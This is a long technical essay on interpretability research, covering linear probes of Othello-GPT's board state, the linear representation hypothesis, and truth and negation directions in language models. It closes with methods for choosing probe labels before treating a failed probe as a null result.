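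The difference mattered for the wider argument about what these models understand. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the failure of linear probes let sceptics argue that the board was merely recoverable from the activations, as jet streams are from a climate model that nobody would say understands them. The linear result makes this argument harder to maintain, but I put more weight on the edits, which had already shown in 2022 that the model used the information that the nonlinear probe read.

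### A test of the linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property a researcher might want to measure or change, such as the sentiment of a review or the owner of a disc. Early support came from word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". This pattern was less general than it first seemed. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recall that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

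Nanda has a more specific picture, in which features can vary independently and a later layer can extract any combination of them with one linear map. He expects this because networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which make linear features easy to use. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates two parts of this picture, that a network may store features by adding their directions together and that later layers may be able to read each feature with a weighted sum. The paper proves that storing features this way does not guarantee that a weighted sum can read them, because nonlinear decoding can recover more features than linear decoding from the same number of neurons.

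Nanda sees the Othello result as a test that the linear representation hypothesis could have failed. The hypothesis predicted that simpler linear features lay behind the representation that had seemed nonlinear in 2022, and he found them. He says this shows the hypothesis's "real predictive power", but he considers it only moderate evidence about models in general.

The test was less risky than it sounds, because the prediction did not specify the features. If Nanda had found nothing after his 20 hours, a supporter could have said he should keep looking. But researchers can demonstrate a nonlinear code directly, by finding the shape that the activations form. Lee, Canby and colleagues list several cases, including a recurrent network that uses concentric layers to store an item's position in a sequence. If Othello-GPT had stored the colours in such a shape, Nanda's expectation would have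 been wrong.

The evidence is strong for this model, because a linear probe would be very unlikely to read a truly nonlinear code almost perfectly after a change of labels that depends on a single bit. It is much weaker for other models. Nanda points out that Othello has one correct board at every move, and that the model probably has more capacity than it needs, whereas language models have less than they need.

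How far the result generalises also depends on which version of the hypothesis is meant. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a weak version, that networks represent some features linearly, from a strong one, that they represent all features linearly. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, since even a long list of linear features would not rule out nonlinear ones. Othello-GPT adds an example to that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

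### Linear in what?

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the role of labels with an imagined neuron. Suppose that a model computes the gravitational force between two objects, which is proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance between them. Researchers find a neuron whose activation is

n = d²

The neuron's activation is the squared distance, so researchers might call it either a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They would be disagreeing only about which quantity to name, not about what the neuron does.

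Probing for the wrong variable would matter much less here than it did in Othello. If distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe for d would still explain about 94% of the variance in d, because d and d² rise together. In Othello, a linear probe can recover almost nothing about black and white from relative labels. Computing d from d² also requires no other information, whereas converting relative labels into colours requires knowing whose turn it is.

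Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". I think their example supports a slightly stronger claim. The formula for the force uses d², which is a reason to describe the feature as d² rather than d, whatever the observer's taste. Similarly, the rule for legal moves in Othello is simpler in terms of mine and theirs. This doesn't settle the matter, though, because a network could compute the same force from d.

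### Could relabelling make any code linear?

If researchers may rename a feature whenever a linear probe fails, they may never have to admit that a code is nonlinear. Lee, Canby and colleagues make this objection to the weak version of the hypothesis, whose supporters can dismiss any counterexample by saying that it isn't one of the features they meant. In the discussion below his post, Smith says that people often rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer.

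Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues count this as a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis because no single direction runs from Monday to Sunday. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. The circle lies in a plane, and a linear probe could read a day's two coordinates in that plane. The circle therefore refutes the hypothesis only if a feature has to be one-dimensional.

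If any relabelling were allowed, the hypothesis would be empty. For each square, we could pick a random direction in activation space and label the disc A if the activations are positive along it and B if they are not. A linear probe could read these labels perfectly from any network, even an untrained one. But recovering black and white would require a list of the cases in which A means black, and that list would contain all the complexity that the probe seemed to avoid. It would have one entry for every disc in every position, or about 2,000 entries for a 60-move game (59 positions with an average of 34 discs).

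The relative labels are far more constrained because they exchange the two colours on the whole board at once. The list therefore needs only one entry per position, or 59 for the game. That allows only 2⁵⁹ possible lists, compared with about 2²⁰⁰⁶ when labels can be exchanged disc by disc. If nobody passes, the entries alternate, so the list can be replaced by the short rule of exchanging the labels when White is to move.

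Relabelling by turn also could not have made every nonlinear code linearly readable, because it leaves the labels unchanged in every position where Black is to move. If the activations for white discs formed a shell around those for black discs, the shell would remain in those positions, and a linear probe would still fail. It would also fail if the model stored only how many times each disc had flipped. Relabelling by turn works only if the colours are already linearly readable within each player's positions, with the direction reversed between them. A researcher could have tried dozens of other whole-board exchanges, but each would have worked only under a similar condition.

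The symmetry of the rules also narrows the choice of labels. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the legal moves stay the same. This swap changes the black and white labels but not the relative ones, so the relative labels contain exactly what the legal moves depend on. Anyone could have worked this out from the rules before training a model. That weakens the charge that the labels were chosen after the fact to make the linear probe succeed, even though Nanda found them by studying a neuron and saw the symmetry in hindsight.

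The relative labels are not the only ones that respect the symmetry, however. One could label each disc by whether it matches the disc on D4, a square that is never empty, and add one bit for whether the player to move owns D4. The exchange leaves these labels unchanged too, and they contain the same information. But "matches D4" is a product of two relative labels, so a linear probe should have much the same trouble with it as with black and white.

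Symmetry also doesn't force a model to use relative labels. Unless someone has passed, the number of discs on the board shows whose turn it is. A position and the same position with the colours swapped therefore can't both occur in games without passes, so the model never has to treat them alike. With relative labels, though, it can reuse its detectors for short lines of discs, which do occur with the colours both ways round, instead of learning each pattern twice.

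Steering rules out labels that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Pushing the activations along the relative directions makes the model produce the moves that are legal on a chosen board. Pushing them along the directions for the random A and B labels would not, even though a probe could read those labels perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues successfully used their probe's weights as steering vectors, but the probe's accuracy did not guarantee that this would work. As Yao and colleagues explain, a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of 512 numbers. If the activations are rewritten in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, a displacement v becomes Av, while probe weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same score. For example, if there are two coordinates and the first is doubled, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1) but the probe (1, 1)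 becomes (½, 1), so the two no longer point the same way. In the Othello variant with adjacent placement and flipping, Brodjian and colleagues' probe read the board well, but its directions steered the model only weakly.

### Making the claim precise enough to fail

Lee, Canby and colleagues propose to solve the problem by making each claim local. A researcher first fixes the model, the layer, the feature, the set of inputs and the error they will tolerate. The model represents the feature linearly if some weights W and constants b keep the average error of

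W·(activations) + b

within that tolerance. Whether the model uses the feature is a separate claim, which requires an edit that changes the output in the predicted way.

With a tolerance of 1%, the claim "Othello-GPT linearly represents mine, theirs and empty after the seventh layer, on random games" passes. The same claim about black, white and empty fails by a wide margin. Either claim can be wrong without affecting the other, and the labels in either one can't be changed after the result is known.

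The drawback is that little remains of the general hypothesis. It was useful to Nanda because it applied to a case nobody had yet solved and gave him a reason to keep looking. A catalogue of local results can do that only by suggesting that linear codes are common. It may be best to treat the general hypothesis as a guide to where to search, and the local claims as what experiments can confirm or refute.

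Failed probes are also limited as evidence because, as a commenter on Smith's post observes, current methods may not be able to tell a network with nonlinear features from one whose linear features people don't recognise. Before March 2023, Othello-GPT seemed to have nonlinear features because people hadn't recognised its linear ones.

### How simple must the readout be?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, whose 2025 definition of a world model limits the complexity of the readout, also limit the choice of labels. In simplified notation, they require

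g(activations) = φ(world)

where g is the readout, φ is the function that turns the state of the world into labels, and both come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Without the limit on φ, a researcher could take any function of the activations and declare its output to be the model of the world.

The second limit excludes the random A/B labels, since nothing simple about the game determines them. It allows both the black/white and the mine/theirs labels, because each pair takes a few words to define. The researcher must choose the class of functions in advance but not the particular labels, so it was legitimate to try relative labels after absolute ones had failed.

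Both versions of the board qualify if g may be a small network with one hidden layer, but only the relative version qualifies if g must be linear. The 2023 result therefore shows that the evidence for a world model still holds under a stricter limit on g.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input. Standard Othello seems to meet this condition, while the variants without flips do not. A world model is "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the output. The board state should meet this condition because many boards share the same set of legal moves. A world model is "causal" if it predicts how some aspect of the output varies, including after an edit.

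A world model is called "causally complete" only if it fully determines the output. The relative board would be enough to play legal moves perfectly, but Othello-GPT also seems to use shortcuts late in the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg take such findings to mean that the board explains only part of what the network does.

### Are directions the basic units?

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. It treats "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" as unrelated, although they share a label and concern neighbouring squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether a probe could build these directions from shared parts. They used a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for storing structured information in neural networks. It represents each fact as the product of a vector for a role (here, a square) and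 a vector for whatever fills it (here, a label), then adds the products.

Their probe gives label c on square s the score

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h)

Here h is the vector of 512 activations, and M is a learned linear map that turns h into a table B, called the binding matrix. In the version they studied most, B has 52 rows and two columns. The vector r_s has 52 numbers and represents the square, while f_c has two and represents the label. Multiplying B by f_c combines the two columns into 52 numbers that describe where on the board label c applies. Weighting those numbers by r_s and adding them up gives the score for one square.

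If B had 64 rows, each r_s could contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the formula would just look up that square's row. B has only 52 rows, so the squares have to share them.

For any given square and label, the score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the products in the formula don't bring back the nonlinear reading. The vectors r_s and f_c are the same for every position, and only B changes, in proportion to h. Black and white are different because they require multiplying the turn by the relative label, and both of these change during the game.

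The factored probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, about 57.5% of the linear probe's 98,304. That comparison overstates how much structure the factored probe found. Adding the same amount to all three scores for a square doesn't change the prediction, so two directions per square are enough, and a linear probe without the redundant third direction would have 65,536 parameters. Most of the reduction in parameters comes from dropping that direction, while sharing between squares accounts for the reduction from 64 rows to 52.

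Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also tested whether simply compressing the linear probe would work as well as factoring it. They kept only the strongest components of the trained linear probe. With about as many parameters as the factored probe, the compressed probe scored 85%, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the factored probe, which was trained within its constraints, while the compressed probe seems not to have been retrained after compression. A linear probe trained from the start with the same number of dimensions would be a fairer comparison.

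The square vectors are better evidence of shared structure. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, this distance explained only 24%. Typical Othello positions therefore produce some of this geometry on their own, but the model's activations add a good deal to it.

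To edit a square, the researchers replaced its old label in the binding matrix with a new one,

ΔB = r_s (f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and converted the change back into a change in the activations. In 1,000 test cases this left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Ordinary linear edits did equally well, so the edits don't favour one description over the other. The researchers also tried many strengths for each case, which makes success easier for both methods.

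The linear directions could also be recovered from the factored probe. Multiplying out r_s, f_c and M gives one direction for each square and label, and these directions closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. With 64 rows the match was nearly perfect, as expected, because the factored probe is then large enough to copy the linear one. The match remained close with 56 rows, when the factored probe is too small to do so.

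These results make it risky to treat each direction as a basic unit of the model. The direction for "D4 is mine" may combine a part for D4 with a part for "mine", and a researcher who collects directions one at a time could read every square correctly without noticing this. But Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim that Othello-GPT itself builds the board this way. A matching change to M can cancel a change to the square vectors and leave every score the same, so even a perfect fit would not show which set of parts the model uses.

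## Does the same thing happen in other models?

The evidence from Othello-GPT is strong because researchers compared absolute and relative labels and changed nothing else. Researchers studying other game-playing models already knew this result, so they tended to use relative labels from the start and did not report how well absolute labels would have worked.

### Othello with other rules

The relative board also appears in other models trained on Othello. Hazineh and colleagues found it in models of several sizes, and Chawla and colleagues cite Yuan and Søgaard (2025) for a replication across architectures and training setups. Chawla and colleagues also trained transformers the same size as Othello-GPT on ordinary Othello and three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the outermost two discs of a captured line. In DelFlank, a player can place a disc next to any of their own, and captured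 discs leave the board instead of flipping. Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. They trained some models on 20 million games of one kind and others on 40 million games split equally between two kinds.

Linear probes accurately classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every game, though they were less accurate in early layers and in models trained on two games. The study shows that these relative labels also work under new rules, but it didn't test whether absolute labels still fail.

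The study's main new evidence is about how much two games share inside one model. For each label on each square, Chawla and colleagues compared the probe's direction for ordinary Othello with its direction for the variant. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was about 0.95 for NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 for DelFlank. For Iago it was 0.03, no higher than expected by chance.

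However, Iago has the same boards as ordinary Othello under different names, so the model might store them in the same arrangement, but rotated. The rotation that best lined up the two sets of directions raised their similarity to 0.98. Some of that similarity comes from having only 192 directions to line up in 512 dimensions, since even shuffled directions reach 0.68. In a stricter test, the researchers fitted a single rotation to activations from all layers, gave the model ordinary Othello moves, and rotated its activations after one layer. The model then predicted the matching Iago moves almost perfectly, unless the rotation came after the last layer.

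Pushing the activations along the ordinary Othello probe's directions also changed the model's moves in a variant, almost as reliably as using the variant's own probe, even in DelFlank. One model can apparently reuse the mine, theirs and empty format for games with quite different rules. Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so the exact figures might change if the training were repeated.

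The study also includes a low probe score that relabelling by turn would not fix, because the probe already used relative labels. Some lists of moves are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank but lead to different boards. Random DelFlank games almost never produce such a list beyond about 12 moves. On these lists, with relative labels for both boards, the probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate after layer 5, while the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. Apparently, the model had classified the lists as ordinary Othello and its representation of the DelFlank board had degraded. Pushing the model's activations towards DelFlank after layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, which suggests that the model had not fully computed that board before the push.

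### Chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human chess games. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

A linear probe classified each square as empty or as one of the six kinds of chess piece in either colour, giving 13 categories. Following Nanda and colleagues' finding about relative labels, Karvonen trained one set of 64 probes on the positions at White's moves and another on the positions at Black's. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights.

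This design does not test relative labels against absolute ones. Within each set of probes the player is always the same, so "white pawn" and "my pawn" mean the same thing, and the probes would score just as well on a model that stored absolute colours. Comparing the two sets would distinguish these cases, because if the model stores relative labels, the direction for a white pawn at White's moves should resemble the direction for a black pawn at Black's moves. Nanda made this kind of comparison for Othello, but Karvonen does not report one for chess. He also does not report a single set of probes trained on absolute colours across all moves.

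There is also less reason to expect purely relative labels in chess. Exchanging the colours and the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged in Othello but not in chess, where white pawns move up the board and black pawns move down. A player's own pawn on e4 can advance to e5 if the player is White, but to e3 if the player is Black. Chess has the same symmetry only if the board is also mirrored from top to bottom. A chess model that uses relative labels therefore also needs to track which colour is to move, or to represent the board from the current player's side.

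A failed probe for absolute colours would be harder to notice in chess than in Othello. A piece on a2 is nearly always white, so a probe for that square could often get the colour right by predicting white every time.

Karvonen's edits show that the model uses what the probes found. When he subtracted the probe's direction for a piece that the larger model was about to move, 92% of the model's moves were legal on the board without that piece, up from about 41% before the edit. But the edit works under either labelling, for the same reason that the probes are accurate under either.

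Karvonen reports that Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried the same techniques, including relabelling, on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that the collection of human games was too small, and used about 120 times as many chess games. His probes' high accuracy supports this explanation, although chess differs from Othello in many other ways.

### Go

Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) studies Leela Zero, a network that learned Go by playing against itself. Du writes that the network has no concept of black and white stones, only of the player's own stones and the opponent's. Nanda came across this remark after his own discovery and recognised it as the same observation.

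The Leela Zero result is much weaker evidence, because the network's input already uses relative labels. The input consists of 18 grids the size of the board. Eight mark the current player's stones at the last eight time steps, eight mark the opponent's, and two indicate whether Black or White is to move. Othello-GPT received only a list of moves and had to compute which discs belonged to which player.

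A reader of Du's post objected that the network must know which player is Black, because White receives extra points (komi) for moving second. Another reader replied that the last two grids supply this information. So swapping the colours isn't a perfect symmetry in Go either, but besides the relative board the network needs only one bit for whose turn it is, rather than a colour for every stone.

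### Truth and negation in language models

Language models provide a closer parallel to the reversal in Othello. Several groups have looked for a truth direction, a direction in a model's activations along which true statements score high and false ones low. Marks and Tegmark found such directions for simple factual statements that carried over between topics. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier truth probes failed on negated statements.

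Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this failure across the 32 layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on negated ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. AUROC is 1 when every true statement scores higher than every false one, 0.5 at chance, and 0 when every false statement scores higher than every true one.

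From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they separated true from false but with the labels reversed. In the middle layers the reversal disappeared, and a probe trained on affirmative statements worked well on negated ones.

The four kinds of statement show how this can happen.

| Statement | Do city and country match? | Negated? | True? |
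|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes | yes |

Let m be +1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't. Let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Then

t = n × m

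This has the same form as c = p × r in Othello. Truth corresponds to black and white, matching to mine and theirs, and negation to the turn bit. On affirmative statements, t and m are equal, so a probe trained only on these might learn either. If it learns m, it will get every negated statement wrong.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. This is unlikely to fully explain what they capture, because all the training statements were affirmative, so this feature could not have separated the true ones from the false. The probes more likely detect whether the city and country match, which the model seems to represent before it accounts for the word "not". This match might be only a learned association between the two names.

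### Truth and matching in the same layer

Unlike Othello-GPT, Llama stores both quantities. Poulis and colleagues used a method from Bürger and colleagues to estimate a general truth direction, which works for all the statements, and a polarity-dependent direction, which reverses on negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance in the activations, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one.

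A rough calculation shows why the balance matters. Suppose the activations contain t·g + m·q, where g and q are perpendicular directions for truth and matching. On affirmative statements m = t, so the signal is t(g + q), and a probe trained on them learns roughly the direction g + q. On negated statements m = −t, and the probe's score becomes

(g + q)·(tg − tq) = t(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe's answers are right if truth is the stronger signal and reversed if matching is stronger. If the two are equally strong, they cancel and the probe does no better than guessing. This fits the pattern across layers, where the answers are reversed at layer 7, the two signals are equally strong at layer 12, and the probe transfers successfully in later layers.

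Bürger and colleagues studied only layer 12 and proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional space there. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 is in the middle of a transition, and that one of the two directions would have dominated at an earlier or later layer.

The choice of layer also complicates comparisons between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics for both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the earlier failures came from the models, not the probes.

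The trend may be real, but Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer. A model could fail because it has no general truth direction, or because that direction becomes dominant only in later layers. For the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Mixed results across topics would be expected at those layers.

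The success threshold also groups together different kinds of failure. An AUROC of 0.45 is close to guessing, while an AUROC of 0 would mean that the activations separate true from false perfectly, but with the sign reversed.

### Where the comparison with the turn breaks down

Llama's middle layers contain a direction for truth itself, but Othello-GPT never seems to develop one for black and white. This is probably because Othello-GPT can predict moves without representing absolute colours, while a language model often has to represent whether a whole sentence is true to predict what comes next.

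The probes also failed in different ways. The linear Othello probes were trained on both players' turns but could not combine the turn with the relative label, which probes with a hidden layer could do. The truth probes were trained only on affirmative statements, so their training data had no examples of what "not" does. A hidden layer could not make up for that, and some of the probes that failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests were in fact nonlinear. The Othello probe that Nanda trained on odd moves and applied to even ones is a better match. It worked fairly well once he swapped black and white in its answers.

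In these datasets, a single bit is enough to record negation because every negated statement contains the word "not". In ordinary text, a writer can reverse a claim with "hardly" or "it is a myth that", or deny only part of it. Relative labels for such text would need a more complex rule than the one for Othello, which only checks whose turn it is.

A probe can also score low because the model has not yet computed the answer at the layer being probed, and new labels would not fix that. For statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", Poulis and colleagues could read truth only from later layers, presumably because the model has to do the arithmetic first. They also found that instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the truth directions considerably and could make probes transfer better to factual statements. Whether a probe succeeds may therefore depend on the prompt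 as well as on the layer and the labels.

### Models that also store the exclusive-or

A linear probe couldn't read black and white in Othello-GPT because no direction stored the product of the turn and the relative label. Sam Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, found that a larger model does store some products of this kind. He had set out to refute the claim, which he thought was absurd, that if a language model represents two yes-or-no features linearly, it also represents their exclusive-or linearly.

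Marks took statements about cities and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop that ends each statement. The probes could classify the statements by name, by whether they contained "not", and by whether they were true. They could also identify, almost perfectly, which statements had exactly one of "Alice:" and "not", even though the model has no obvious use for that combination.

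Probes for the exclusive-or of "contains not" and "true" also worked. This label is equivalent to the matching label, since the city and country match exactly when a statement is either true or negated, but not both. A researcher who chose either truth or matching as the label would therefore have succeeded with this model.

As in Othello, a linear probe can get three of the four cases right without any direction for the exclusive-or, here by answering "at least one of the two holds". The score to beat in these tests is therefore 75%, not 50%. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, linear probes could still read the name and the "not", but could not beat 75% on their exclusive-or. This means the trained model's direction came from training, not just from passing two features through a large network.

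Replies to the post suggest that the finding is not universal, though Othello-GPT is a clearer counterexample than the two they describe. One reader combined the Alice feature with the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes scored above 90% on each feature and at most 75% on the exclusive-or, but the reader had low confidence in this result. Another reader reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, beat 75% only in the last layer and only at step 16,000 of training.

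It is unclear why a model would store exclusive-ors that it doesn't need. They may be useful often enough that the model learns to compute them in general. With directions for two features, a weighted sum and a threshold can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of those features. Adding a direction for the exclusive-or makes all 16 available to later layers. A model may also have to combine "not" with other features to understand a negated sentence, as noted in a reply to Marks.

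Alternatively, the exclusive-or may be a side effect. If the same attention heads help carry two features, the model may store one feature slightly differently when the other is present, and a probe can detect the difference. One reader found that randomly initialised networks produced readable exclusive-ors on artificial data, but only when the input repeated each feature many times. Marks leaned towards a related explanation, in which a probe adds up weak signals from many other features, but was not satisfied with any of the explanations.

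No model could store every combination of its features. A thousand features have 499,500 pairs, and the number of larger combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Even if a model stores many pairwise products, a linear probe could still fail to read a label that depends on several features at once.

If large models do store many exclusive-ors, a poor choice of labels is less likely to produce a null result, but it is harder to know what a successful probe has learned. When one feature is constant in the training data, the probe cannot distinguish the target from the target's exclusive-or with that feature. It then learns a mixture of the two directions, as in the calculation for truth and matching, and may fail when the constant feature changes. If the two directions were equally strong, probes would fail to transfer between almost any two datasets. But Marks's truth probes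 transferred well from statements beginning with "Alice" to those beginning with "Bob", and less well from affirmative to negated statements. The exclusive-or of the name and "not" also accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than either feature alone, which may be why such mixtures usually have little effect on transfer.

### How often has relabelling reversed a null result?

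There seems to be no estimate of how often this happens in large language models. None of these studies reports a linear probe that failed on a language model and then succeeded when the labels changed but the layer, inputs and kind of probe stayed the same. The work on negation varied the test statements, the layer or the model. Marks found that labels that might have failed still worked. So it is not yet clear whether Othello-GPT is typical or rare.

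Published results are a poor guide to how often this happens in other models, because a researcher whose probe fails may drop the project, or try other labels and report only the ones that worked.

A researcher could test this directly by mixing equal numbers of the affirmative and negated statements about cities and training two linear probes on layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one to predict truth and one to predict matching. If those layers stored only matching, the truth probe would score near chance and the matching probe would succeed, as in Othello. The result would probably be less clear-cut, because the general truth direction already explains about 10% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and a linear probe can read even a weak direction if there is little noise along it.

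## How should labels be chosen before a null result is read?

Nanda came across the relative labels while trying to explain a single neuron. After the linear probes failed in 2022, a researcher could have reached the same labels more directly with a few simple checks on the rules, the data and the probes. Such checks are easy to design in hindsight, so each should also make sense for a model whose internal variables are still unknown.

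### Start with what the task requires

Researchers usually take a probe's labels from the way people describe the data. They could instead start from the model's task and look for changes to the situation that leave the correct output the same. In Othello, the symmetry of the rules is enough to suggest the relative labels, because swapping both the colours of the discs and the player to move changes neither those labels nor the legal moves.

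This check takes a few minutes and doesn't need a trained model. It only produces candidate labels, because other labels, such as whether a disc is the same colour as the one on D4, also stay the same when black and white are swapped.

Language has no rulebook, but a researcher can still ask what the next word depends on. Suppose a model reads a dialogue between Alice and Bob, and the researcher wants to know whether the model tracks their opinions. Predicting what follows "I think" requires the opinion of whoever is speaking. "The speaker's opinion" and "the listener's opinion" are therefore candidate labels, along with the more obvious "Alice's opinion" and "Bob's opinion".

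The right labels may also depend on the layer. According to *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), the early layers of an Othello model capture fixed features such as the edges of the board, while deeper layers capture how the discs change. A probe for the full board could fail with any labels in an early layer because the model has not computed the board yet.

### Look for a variable that reverses the labels

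A linear probe can also fail because the direction that encodes a feature changes with another variable. In Othello, this variable is whose turn it is. In text, it could be the speaker, the position of a word, the format of the prompt, or negation, which reverses some truth probes. A researcher can test each candidate by splitting the data by its value, training a linear probe on each group, and comparing the probes' directions.

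| Probes within each group | Their directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | Similar | The variable doesn't affect the label, and one probe should work on all the data |
| All succeed | Opposite | The variable reverses the label |
| All succeed | Unrelated | The model stores the label differently for each value of the variable |
| All fail | Not informative | The variable isn't the cause, or isn't the only one |

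Nanda found that splitting Othello positions by whose turn it is gives two accurate probes with nearly opposite directions. Splitting them into early and late positions should instead give two inaccurate probes, because both groups still mix the two players' turns.

The researcher could have discovered that the turn matters without suspecting it beforehand. If nobody passes, the same player is always to move at a given move number, so a separate probe for each move number should also succeed. If the model stores the relative labels in the same way throughout the game, any two of these probes would have similar directions when their move numbers are both odd or both even, and opposite directions otherwise. A table of the similarities would look like a chessboard, and the turn would be the obvious explanation. Splitting the data this finely requires many games, but Othello games are easy to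 generate, and every full game supplies one example for each move number.

Splitting can also make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a researcher splits the positions by which colour is ahead. Most discs are black in one group and white in the other, so a probe that always predicts the leading colour is right more than half the time in both groups, even without information about individual discs. Each group therefore needs its own baseline, such as the score from always guessing each square's most common state.

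### Multiply the activations by the variable

Each probe in a split learns from only part of the data. If the variable p has two values, +1 and −1, a single probe can learn from all of it by computing each score as

score = w₁·x + p(w₂·x) + constant

where x is the activation vector and w₁ and w₂ are two sets of learned weights. When p is +1 the probe's direction is w₁ + w₂, and when p is −1 it is w₁ − w₂. Properties that the model stores in the same way for both values of p rely on w₁, and properties that reverse rely on w₂. With the turn as p, the Othello probe should use w₁ to recognise empty squares and w₂ to tell black discs from white ones. If p has nothing to do with the labels, adding w₂ should not improve the score on new data.

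Including whose turn it is (p) might make the probe more accurate even if the activations contain nothing useful. The fair comparison is therefore with an ordinary linear probe that receives p as an extra input. In Othello this input helps little, because someone told just whose turn it is could guess only slightly more than half of the colours correctly.

It makes sense to search through candidate variables by multiplication, which is quick, and then relabel the data for the ones that work, because relabelling is the stricter test.

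### When a nonlinear probe does better

In 2022 the best linear probes got 20.4% of squares wrong, and the best nonlinear probes got 1.7% wrong. A gap this large is a good reason to try other labels, but it doesn't show that a linear probe would succeed with them, because a truly nonlinear code would produce the same gap.

If the search for better labels succeeds, the gap between the nonlinear and linear probes should close. This is more informative than a rise in the linear probe's score, because labels that are easier to predict could also raise that score but would normally help both probes. In Garg's measurements, the nonlinear probe led by about 15 points with absolute labels and had no advantage with relative ones, even though simple inputs predicted the two sets of labels about equally well.

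Often a nonlinear probe does no better than a linear one, which leaves no gap to guide the choice of labels. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for ways of pooling a language model's activations into one vector, compares the two kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Both score almost perfectly on easy concepts and close to chance on hard ones, many of which are syntactic. *PoolBench* concludes that a more expressive probe would not have detected the hard concepts.

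In a problem like the one in Othello, a nonlinear probe with a small hidden layer can combine the turn with the relative label. If both the linear and nonlinear probes fail despite enough training data, a single reversing variable that the activations also contain is unlikely to explain the failure. But both probes could still fail if the label depends on whether an odd or even number of many features are present, which is hard for a small network to learn. Pooling could also have discarded the information before it reached either probe, so a researcher should try other tokens and layers before concluding that the model lacks the concept.

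### Score only what is hard to predict

Scored only on occupied squares, the linear probes with absolute labels would be right about 53% of the time, which is plainly a failure. Their 75% accuracy looks like partial success because it includes the empty squares. Comparing the probes with a random network or a baseline that uses simple inputs leads to the same conclusion, but leaving out the empty squares is easier and can be done before any other comparison.

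The choice of squares made an even larger difference in chess. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen describes an attempt to reconstruct the board from the first layer of a chess model, which contains very little information about the board. The reconstruction scored 0.52 out of 1 when pieces that had not moved were included, and 0.01 when they were left out. Early in a game, the number of moves played is enough to guess where most pieces are.

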